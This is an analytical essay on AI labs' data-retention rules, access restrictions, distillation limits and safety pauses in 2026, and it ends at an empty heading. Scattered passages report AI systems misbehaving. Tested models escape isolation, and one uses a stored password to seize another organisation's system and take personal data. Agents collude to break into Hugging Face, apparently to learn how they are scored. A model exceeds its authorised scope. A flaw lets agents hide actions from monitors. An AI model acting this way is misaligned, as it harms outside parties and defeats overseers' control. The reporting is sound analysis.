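Under a zero-retention agreement, a lab doesn't store a business customer's prompts or the model's answers. This protects trade secrets and client files, but the lab then lacks the records it needs to spot misuse spread over many requests.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, be stored for 30 days on every platform where it offered the models. The rule didn't affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It did give Anthropic records from businesses that had previously used the API, a cloud company or Claude Code without leaving records. But when customers bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's agent platform, the cloud company kept the records. Anthropic said its staff couldn't read stored conversations by default, and that a small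 group of reviewers could see them only in limited circumstances, such as after an automated warning.

Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a company report saying the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI didn't follow, and offers eligible customers zero retention with its most advanced models. Anthropic's prospectus also discusses the problem, and thezvi blames it for part of Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter of 2026, but nobody outside the company can tell how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule itself.

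Some of the resistance comes from the labs' own move into applications. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told Semafor that companies have to send a lab all their intellectual property to keep up, and that it is uncomfortable to send it to "somebody who might be trying to replace you". He said he wasn't himself afraid of Anthropic. Anthropic's promise not to train on the stored data doesn't remove that worry. A lab that sold only models would win customers' trust more easily. Making applications gives a lab more control over the people who use them, but it also makes the lab's other customers less willing to accept monitoring.

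Anthropic changed course in September, announcing safeguards that it said would protect customers as well as zero data retention does while still letting it police malicious use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as a retreat after pushback from businesses. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls it a softening, which is more accurate because the standard retention period is still 30 days.

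The first version of the new system came out on 23 November. Customers still have to keep their records for 30 days, but they can store them in their own cloud account and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, occasionally scans the records for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation. Anthropic also gets an alert, but can't see the conversation.

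Alerting the customer should work well when a criminal has taken over an employee's account, because the employer wants to stop the attack and has the evidence. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, since the alert warns the people Anthropic would want to investigate. Anthropic could still close the account, but it would have to act without seeing what happened, and a false alarm could cut off a bank or a law firm.

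Until the new system is widely available, Anthropic is offering some customers ordinary zero retention. *Covered Models* says Anthropic's real-time filters still check all these customers' traffic and that the company can withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse. The filters can stop a plainly dangerous request, but Anthropic won't have stored records to search for misuse that develops more slowly. Amazon has a weaker compromise for two older OpenAI models. It keeps traffic for up to 30 days if a filter has flagged it, according to Amazon documentation quoted in the forum thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*. That protects most customers' privacy, but it could miss an attack made up of requests that each look innocent.

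OpenAI is testing a system that would hide customers' prompts and the model's answers from the company, even while its computers process them. Safety filters might still work if they ran inside the protected part of the system. But OpenAI's staff couldn't read a suspicious conversation afterwards, so they would have much less evidence when deciding whether to close an account.

### Break-ins during tests

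Controls on customer products don't apply to a lab's own tests, and OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during such a test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes four models that reached external computer systems during safety evaluations, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had left the internet connected, although its instructions said to turn it off. While trying to finish an impossible task, one model found a stored password, used it to take control of another organisation's system and obtained someone's personal data.

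These cases involved no customer account to close and no user to ask for permission. The tests relied on isolation, which failed. Product controls can still help with a lab's everyday work. For example, Anthropic uses auto mode for its own programming, and auto mode stopped Claude from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of chips. But a filter that blocked every attack would defeat the purpose of testing whether a model can break into computers.

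## When a lab limits access to its strongest models, is the reason safety or competition?

The reason is often both, because the same restriction can serve safety and competition. A model that finds security flaws in software can help a criminal break into a hospital, help the hospital fix the flaw first, or help a startup build a security scanner that competes with the lab's own. Restricting the model keeps it from all three unless the lab makes exceptions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says selective access gives the two labs "the best of both worlds", since they can keep hacking abilities away from criminals and still sell them to approved customers.

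Outsiders can't observe a lab's motives, but they can compare a restriction with what the lab would do if safety were its only reason. The restriction would target a stated danger and apply to the lab's own products wherever their users pose the same danger. Outsiders could apply for an exception by showing that they are trustworthy. The lab would disclose the restriction and say what would end it. The table applies these criteria to restrictions on cyber abilities, on tasks related to building AI, and on distillation. The answers in the last two columns are for Anthropic.

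| | Cyber abilities | Building AI | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a named danger? | Yes, attacks on important software | Yes, but Anthropic is unsure how serious it is | Yes, copies without safeguards |
| Do the lab's own products face the limit? | Mostly, but Anthropic's security scanner doesn't | Yes, though its researchers apparently didn't | Anthropic can train on Claude's answers |
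| Can qualified outsiders apply? | Yes, though at first Anthropic chose them | Neither of its verification programmes is for this | Only by asking Anthropic to waive its terms |
| Did the lab disclose it? | Yes, but not every partner's name | Yes, but at first not to the users affected | In general terms |
| Is there a condition for lifting it? | Better safeguards | None stated with the limit | No obvious one |

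A restriction can fail one of these tests for a good reason, and a lab with commercial aims could design a restriction that passes most of them. The results are still better evidence of the lab's motives than its own account.

### Cyber abilities in Mythos and Astra

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. It hoped to release models of this class more widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

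The list of partners is good evidence against a purely competitive motive. It included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own AI models, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software. A lab that mainly wanted to keep the ability from competitors would have been unlikely to start with these companies. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon weren't ordinary competitors, since they also sell Claude through their clouds, and OpenAI was not among the named partners.

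How Anthropic chose customers is less reassuring. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet its security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. But it declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check whether it had passed over competitors. In October it opened Mythos to applications from security teams, with three levels of access. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this kind of work, but it still decides who gets access.

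Anthropic seemed to meet its own condition for a wider release surprisingly fast. On 2 June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to sell Mythos-level abilities to the general public. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the more capable successor to Mythos Preview, but with extra filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the public release came less than three months after the company had judged existing safeguards insufficient.

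The two statements are compatible, because Fable didn't offer the dangerous abilities to the public. Its filters sent high-risk cyber and biology requests, along with some legitimate ones, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Approved partners got Mythos 5, without the relevant filters. The restriction had therefore narrowed from the whole model to its dangerous abilities, as it should if safety was the reason. Anthropic also doesn't seem to be using scarcity to charge more. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the restricted November version at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same price as the public Fable 5.2.

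Anthropic's own security product, Claude Security, is harder to explain by safety alone. It scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches. From 21 August it could use Mythos 5, while most outside developers still couldn't. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from letting people instruct the model directly. A customer that receives only flaws found in its own code and suggested patches has much less chance to use the model for an attack.

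That is a sound reason to sell the ability inside a product, but the product doesn't have to be Anthropic's. Another company could build a scanner with the same limits, and Anthropic said it was working with partners to put Mythos into their tools. But Anthropic's own scanner got Mythos first. By November any Claude Enterprise customer could use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without verification, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 missed 10.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5 missed 18.7% even with its safeguards off. A startup whose scanner had to use Opus would be at a disadvantage until Anthropic approved it for Mythos.

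OpenAI limits access in a similar way. It had rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber ability, and Astra refuses some cyber requests. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a version of Astra. OpenAI trained it to find flaws and stay within the scope a researcher sets, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The model went first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could make attacks much more powerful, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). Security teams can apply through the Daybreak programme, which has thousands of members. At launch, only some customers in its Daybreak Red tier, which is for simulated attacks, got the new model.

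Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier, put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the restricted ones. If the gap is only a few months, a slow approval process could use up most of the head start that staged access is meant to give defenders.

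### The US government's part

The US government has restricted access too, sometimes against a lab's commercial interests. According to 龙, the Trump administration pressed both labs to release some new models in stages, with customers approved individually, because it feared criminals would misuse them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that OpenAI launched the model in June to about 20 partners that the government had approved under an executive order.

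Anthropic had a harsher experience. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the government used export controls to order the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Accounts differ on how far the shutdown reached. *Frontier No More?*, an essay by the venture capital firm Madrona, says both models became unavailable on 12 June. Tunguz says Fable was unavailable outside the United States for about three weeks, and that the order required Anthropic to verify foreign nationals. With the government's approval, Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations.

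The government's order cost Anthropic sales of its newest models, so competition between labs doesn't explain it. But safety may not have been the government's only reason. A rule based on nationality excludes German hospitals as well as German criminals, and it helps the United States keep a technological lead. Anthropic had itself argued in April that America and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. The government was also a possible customer. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was discussing federal use of Mythos Preview while other officials were trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A list of permitted users therefore isn't neutral just because the government approved it.

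### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it also limited how well the model could help people build frontier AI models. The limit covered work such as preparing a model's initial training, linking thousands of chips together and designing AI chips. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic altered these requests or steered the model's internal activity, and users got weaker answers without being told. Fable didn't refuse the requests or pass them to an older model.

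Anthropic disclosed the limit on the day of release, but in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That suggests the filter was narrow, though the few people it affected would have been those to whom the ability mattered most.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the reaction began within hours and included people who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the limit strengthened the claim that labs exaggerate safety risks to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. If he is right, the frontier would keep advancing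 and Anthropic would hold more of the power.

Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and began sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notifying the user. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and block fewer innocent requests, which let Anthropic ship sooner.

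This is a plausible engineering reason, but the hidden version did damage that a refusal doesn't. A researcher who is refused can use another model, while one who unknowingly gets a deliberately poor answer may abandon a good idea or publish a wrong result. The system card also assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude could undermine research at other AI developers, and Anthropic had built a small version of the same behaviour into Fable.

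Anthropic kept the limit itself and its reason for it. *System Card* (2026) says the company worries about speeding up other developers whose models might be just as dangerous but less well protected, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. The card adds that using Claude to develop competing models already broke Anthropic's terms, and that filters would stop "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Its contents page still calls the original version "competitive use safeguards". The phrase may refer only to the clause in the terms, but it shows how closely the safety and competitive purposes overlapped.

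thezvi thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable to develop frontier models, even if its stance is more about competition than safety. An openly competitive limit would have been easier to defend. A limit based on safety should distinguish careful developers from careless ones, whereas this one applied to a university group and a reckless competitor alike. Anthropic has verification programmes for cyber and life sciences, which would be an obvious model for a third one covering AI research.

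The limit also gave Anthropic's own applications a small advantage. Its apps automatically sent blocked requests to Opus. API customers got an error with a reason, and their software had to retry with another model unless they opted in to automatic switching, which Anthropic was still preparing when it announced the change. Otherwise, Anthropic's general products faced the same filters. Anthropic measures blocked requests in Claude Code and Cowork, so Fable's filters clearly operate there, although 龙 says the labs don't have to reduce performance when a model powers their own applications.

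In November Anthropic changed its method. While training Fable 5.2, it held back gains in some skills useful for building AI, such as improving model designs and writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Help Net Security reports that the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in these areas. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, so its approved customers can't get those gains either.

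This limit could be the strongest sign of a safety motive or the weakest, depending on which version of the model Anthropic's researchers use. If they use the limited one, the company has slowed its own research along with everyone else's, a real sacrifice for a lab that plans to have its models help build their successors. If they have a version without the limit, the limit has widened the gap between Anthropic and its customers.

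### Limits on distillation

Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety risk because a copy can inherit the original model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Claude's filters, however strict, don't apply to requests sent to the copy.

This argument may hold despite the filters on Fable. If Fable won't explain how to attack a bank, nobody can train a copy on those explanations, but a copy trained on its harmless programming answers could still become better at attacks. Anthropic says Mythos Preview became good at hacking because it was good at coding and reasoning, and Fable supplies plenty of examples of both. The copy would probably fall well short of Claude, since training on answers transfers only part of what a model can do.

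Distillers get more from each answer if they obtain the model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. In a long exchange, a developer's software sends earlier parts of the conversation back to the lab, and a distiller can edit them to make Claude reveal how it reasoned. Anthropic now prevents this for every API account. It says the techniques in Fable 5.2 reduce the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. At those rates, copying would still be possible, but a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as much effort to collect the same amount of data. According to 龙, a former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation entirely was basically impossible.

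Supporters of open-source AI reply that open models, including ones distilled from Claude, help developers defend themselves, and they cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence. Defenders do benefit from a model that they can run themselves and that no lab or government can switch off. But attackers get the same benefits, and the security researchers who want fewer limits on Daybreak say attackers are already using open models with the guardrails removed. Copies therefore have benefits that the safety argument leaves out, but this doesn't show that the benefits outweigh the danger.

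A second objection is about fairness. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov complains that Anthropic trained on the open internet and now treats anyone who trains on Claude's answers as a thief. This is a reasonable complaint about who gets to profit, but even if Anthropic is being hypocritical, that would not make a copied model any safer.

The breadth of Anthropic's ban is better evidence of a commercial motive. A small model trained on Claude's answers to sort contracts would gain little dangerous ability, and a lab with safeguards as good as Anthropic's wouldn't create the unprotected copy that Anthropic describes. Yet the ban covers both if their products compete with Anthropic's. A ban designed only for safety would focus on powerful general models and exempt developers that show they have adequate safeguards. Enforcing that would be difficult because distillers don't identify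 themselves, but Anthropic already checks identities and security for its cyber programme.

### Will labs keep their best models for themselves?

In April 2026 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted on X that it was "only a matter of time" before the most powerful models were available only to their creators and everyone else got smaller, distilled versions. The Decoder points out that he had an interest in the question as an investor in Cursor and a member of its board. After the Fable episode, developers told The Information they feared Anthropic would next restrict basic features their applications needed.

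A lab with a narrow lead could give its own products an edge by limiting access to its strongest models. Alex Kantrowitz, who made this economic case in Big Technology in late July, called the scenario unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

The main reason for a lab not to limit access for competitive advantage is that it would immediately lose much of its API revenue in exchange for uncertain profits from products it had yet to build. It would also risk an antitrust investigation, and customers would switch to other suppliers, including open-weight ones. Madrona, which invests in startups that would benefit from this view, says the June shutdown had already made buyers wary of depending on a model that someone else could turn off.

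That July, Sam Altman rejected the idea in an interview. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said of OpenAI's best technology, and he called concentrated power over AI "terrifying". His remarks don't bind OpenAI, but they would make a later reversal embarrassing.

Events since then have mostly gone against the prediction. Fable 5.2 went on general sale in November on Anthropic's platforms and the three big clouds, at a lower price than its predecessor. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic priced at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once partners had used up their free credits. Apart from cyber, biology and AI research, customers can buy essentially the same model that approved organisations use. Tunguz's claim that access has replaced price as the constraint at the frontier therefore doesn't fit most business uses.

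A narrower form of the prediction has held up better. For a few abilities, outsiders need the lab's approval or have to use its product, and the product can get the ability before most competitors do, as happened with Claude Security. Labs could extend that arrangement to other fields without announcing that they had stopped selling their best models. A plausible sign of this would be a lab restricting an ability with little potential for harm, such as reviewing contracts or designing websites, just after launching an application in that field. Neither lab has announced such a restriction so far.

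### What withholding does to outside testing

When a model is on general sale, anyone who can pay can test it, and the lab can't choose who publishes the results. Restrictions reduce this independent testing even when they are justified. For example, someone who tests Fable's hacking skills mostly measures the older Opus model that answers the blocked requests. Anthropic discloses this, and testers see a notice when it happens. The limits in June were hidden, so a tester could have concluded that Fable was poor at AI research.

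Comparing restricted models is harder still. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, but according to a footnote, the two labs' scores come from different tasks. If both models were on sale, an independent group could give them the same tasks, but for now only a tester with access to both can find out which is more dangerous.

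Invited testers can partly make up for this, and in some ways they learn more than the public could. Anthropic gives some of them versions that it hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, which ordinary customers can't buy. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Shortly before the launch, METR also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026).

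But a few invited groups can't replace thousands of users with different purposes. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Ordinary use provides evidence that formal tests may miss, and a lab would get no outside evidence about a model it never let anyone else use.

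If labs sold only applications, researchers could still test them, but they couldn't separate the model's abilities from the harness's or tell which model had produced an answer. They might not even know that a stronger model existed. Anthropic told the public about Mythos Preview while keeping it off the market, but a lab that wanted to keep its advantage secret could choose not to disclose its model.

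A lab can keep information secret now and still let others check it later. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it couldn't describe most of the flaws the model had found, because attackers might have used them before anyone wrote a patch. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document's text. Changing the text changes the code, so once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Labs could do the same with the results of dangerous-capability tests, although a hash can't show whether a lab left some results out.

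## Does dependence on product revenue weaken promises to delay or stop?

Dependence on product revenue probably weakens these promises to some extent, but revenue from selling model access has much the same effect, and it's hard to isolate what products add. A lab can still charge for a model it limits to approved customers, but not for one it delays. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their written promises as their sales grew. However, in 2026 both stopped some training for days or weeks, and OpenAI shelved a release, so the need for revenue hasn't ruled out restraint. None of these halts took away a product that customers were already paying for.

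### From sales to softer promises

The argument is that when a lab depends on product revenue, its leaders soften any promise that might force them to delay a model. Customers expect regular improvements and would leave if the lab delayed while its rivals carried on. The leaders foresee this, and the lab needs those customers' payments to cover bills it can't cancel.

Customers seem to expect new releases. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three people who said Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum since the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. OpenAI's launch may well have influenced the timing, although a model released three days after the report must have been nearly ready. Amodei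 also hadn't promised that Anthropic would slow down alone.

It's less clear that products make customers more impatient. An API customer with routing software can switch in an afternoon when a rival releases a better model. A company whose staff have built their work around Claude Code has more to lose by switching, and may wait a few months for Anthropic to catch up. If applications are as hard to leave as labs hope, a lab that sells them should lose less revenue during a delay. The first step of the argument therefore holds for AI revenue in general, but products could make customers more patient.

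Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, and it owes most of this whether or not it uses the computing power, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In Understanding AI's view, Anthropic will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending.

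But computing bills couldn't force Anthropic to give up a delay of a few months. The stock-market listing added roughly $79.4 billion to the $132 billion it already held, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports another $26 billion from a private share sale. Together, these sums would pay for more than three years of computing at the $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September, though the bills will grow and Anthropic has other costs.

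Investors' expectations may matter more than the need to cover costs. TechCentral.ie reported that shareholders were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion in mid-August, but slower growth had lowered that to around $1.5 trillion by late October. Revenue was still rising by 45% a quarter. A lab whose staff own shares and which plans to raise more money has good reason to fear such a drop, even if it has enough cash to pay for a delay.

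### What six months without a release might cost

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $16.8 billion according to Bloomberg's October report, or $16.96 billion according to the later filing. If models less than six months old earned 80% of it, they brought in about $13.4 billion, using Bloomberg's figure. Rivals' releases put that revenue at risk because customers using recent models might switch to a newer one elsewhere. A pause would not by itself eliminate that revenue, because the models would stay on sale.

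The revenue lost by delaying a release depends on how many customers would leave, how soon, and how much growth the new model would have brought. Suppose Anthropic released nothing for six months. It earns $5.6 billion a month, about $4.5 billion of it from recent models. Suppose also that its models stay competitive for two months, and that 5% of the $4.5 billion then leaves each month. Anthropic would lose 5% of that revenue in the third month, 10% in the fourth, 15% in the fifth and 20% in the sixth. The total is about $2.25 billion, or half of one month's revenue from recent models.

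| Assumption about the six months | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| Every lab stops, and customers spend as they would have anyway | None |
| Rivals continue, and 5% of exposed revenue leaves each month | $2.2 billion |
| Rivals continue, and 15% leaves each month | $6.7 billion |
| Nobody leaves, but revenue stays flat when it would have grown 20% a quarter | $10.8 billion |
| Nobody leaves, but revenue stays flat when it would have grown 45% a quarter | $26.1 billion |

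The rates of leaving and growth are assumptions, apart from the 45%, which was the actual rate in the third quarter. Raising the share of Anthropic's revenue that is exposed from 80% to 100% would increase the second and third losses only to $2.8 billion and $8.4 billion. Growth matters far more. The last row surely overstates the loss, because some growth comes from customers finding more work for the models they already have, but Anthropic is counting on growth. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* reports that someone who attended the company's investor day said it expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year. Its third-quarter pace was about $68 billion a year.

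Anthropic's actual loss would be slightly smaller than these figures if its revenue includes the share that cloud companies keep. But losing a customer wouldn't save Anthropic much, since it has to pay for most of the servers anyway, though it could use the spare capacity for research.

A company with over $200 billion in hand could afford to lose $2 billion to $7 billion, though the loss would be painful. Whether rivals also stop matters most, and Anthropic's stated policy is consistent with that. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow down only if the industry does too. A lab that cared only about safety might adopt the same policy, because pausing alone wouldn't stop other labs from building the same thing.

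### Two promises that changed

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

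OpenAI's reasoning works if its model and the rival's are equally dangerous. A criminal who can already get help from an unprotected model gains little from a second one, so OpenAI would lose customers without preventing much harm. But two models are rarely dangerous in exactly the same ways. The clause could also lower standards step by step, since a lab that only has to be a little safer than its least careful rival gives the next lab a lower standard to beat. And a lab would want to use the clause just when a competitor's launch was drawing away its customers.

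The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models for dangerous abilities from several months to days. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can shorten some tests, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

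Anthropic had made a firmer promise and went further in loosening it. In 2023 it pledged to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. That year, investors valued the company at around $4 billion, and it sold $41 million of AI. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, replaced the pledge with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. By then Anthropic was earning more than a hundred times as much as in 2023, so pausing would have cost it much more money.

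The new version still described a case for stopping. Parallax's *the trust*, a post on a little-known blog, says Anthropic would have to be both leading the race and facing a material risk of catastrophe. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Anthropic wouldn't meet that test if it built a dangerous model while in second place or level with its rivals. No lab has led for long, so the condition that Anthropic be ahead may rarely hold.

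Parallax lists three reasons that Anthropic gave. Uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold was making the public case for safety less clear, hostility to regulation in Washington made the pledge easy to attack, and the hardest safeguards required the whole industry to act together. The post adds an internal explanation from Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic and reportedly said that the strict pledge was pressuring teams to play down their models' capabilities.

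If Karnofsky is right, removing the pledge may have made Anthropic's safety reports more honest, which is a serious argument for removing it. His account also supports the view that dependence on sales weakens promises, because staff would have felt little pressure to shade their results if stopping had done the company little harm. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and given the measurements to outsiders with no stake in the results, though it would then have had to accept a halt on their judgement.

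Neither change shows that products were the cause. Both labs mention competitors, not sales, and Anthropic was still earning most of its money from customers who paid by use, including developers with their own applications.

### What the labs stopped in 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents that should have been isolated from one another worked together and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The break-in led OpenAI to stop part of its training, the first of the year's major pauses. Other pauses and delays followed at all three of the companies below.

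| Lab | What it held back | Stage | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training meant for deployment | Training | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Training and internal use | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Release | Shelved |
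| Anthropic, summer | Some cyber tests and riskier training exercises | Testing and training | Several weeks for the training exercises |
| Anthropic, before late October | The start of training for a new base model | Training | More than a month |
| Meta, by September | A Muse model | Release | Meta released a model called Muse Wonder by mid-October |

A lab that halts training loses no sales at first, because customers keep using its current models. If it is short of computing power, it can even sell some of the freed capacity. It loses sales later if the next model arrives late. Delaying a release costs more, because the lab has already paid to build the model and customers may know it exists. Withdrawing a product costs the most, because the product's income stops at once and customers' work is disrupted.

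Four of the six entries in the table concern stages before release, and the other two concern models that nobody had yet bought, so no customer lost anything. OpenAI's two halts to training are therefore weak evidence that it would give up revenue for safety. GPT-6 Astra still began reaching customers on 3 September, six days after OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest run. But training was the right thing to stop, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and withdrawing ChatGPT wouldn't have prevented the attack.

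OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a safety problem, and it would also be a commercial one, because a bank won't buy an agent that exceeds its permissions. OpenAI may have been protecting its customers, its reputation and the public.

Anthropic's month-long delay also served two purposes. Anthropic wanted better protection against the theft of its intellectual property and of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could use them to build weapons or to compete with Claude. The report describes a late start to training, not the interruption suggested by headlines such as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. If all of Anthropic's growth had slipped by a month at the third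 quarter's pace, the delay would have cost about $2.8 billion in revenue in the following quarter. The actual cost was surely lower, since Anthropic kept releasing other models.

The closest thing to a test of a product withdrawal came in June, when the government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models had been out for only three days, so their suspension provides little evidence of what it would cost to withdraw a product that thousands of companies depend on. Anthropic has been slow to turn away paying customers who break its rules. It keeps earning money from them while it investigates, and expects stricter enforcement to affect its revenue. It estimates that these customers account for 5% to 7% of revenue, which would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic confirmed the violations only afterwards, and cutting customers off on suspicion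 alone would also affect some who hadn't broken the rules.

### Since the start of October

OpenAI paused training because a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It resumed training on 1 October but didn't tell the public until 23 October.

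The agents found weaknesses that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions and improved its ability to shut systems down. It also said its tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online undetected by its monitoring, which does not rule out harder ways.

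Eleven days was evidently enough to find and fix serious problems. Outsiders can't tell whether it was enough to fix the rest, because OpenAI alone decided when the work was done. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported vulnerabilities they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

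Anthropic made its strongest statement on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Read literally, this promise goes beyond the February policy because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's lead or on what rivals do. But Amodei named no test for when confidence was lacking, and Anthropic could abandon a promise made in a speech more easily than a written policy.

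He also told CNBC what pacing means in practice, Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. He said AI progress used to be like driving at 60 miles an hour, and that Anthropic could now go at 200 but might choose 90 and spend the rest of its effort on building the model properly. At 90, the lab would still be moving 50% faster than before, which may be a sensible compromise but is far from stopping.

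### Explanations other than product revenue

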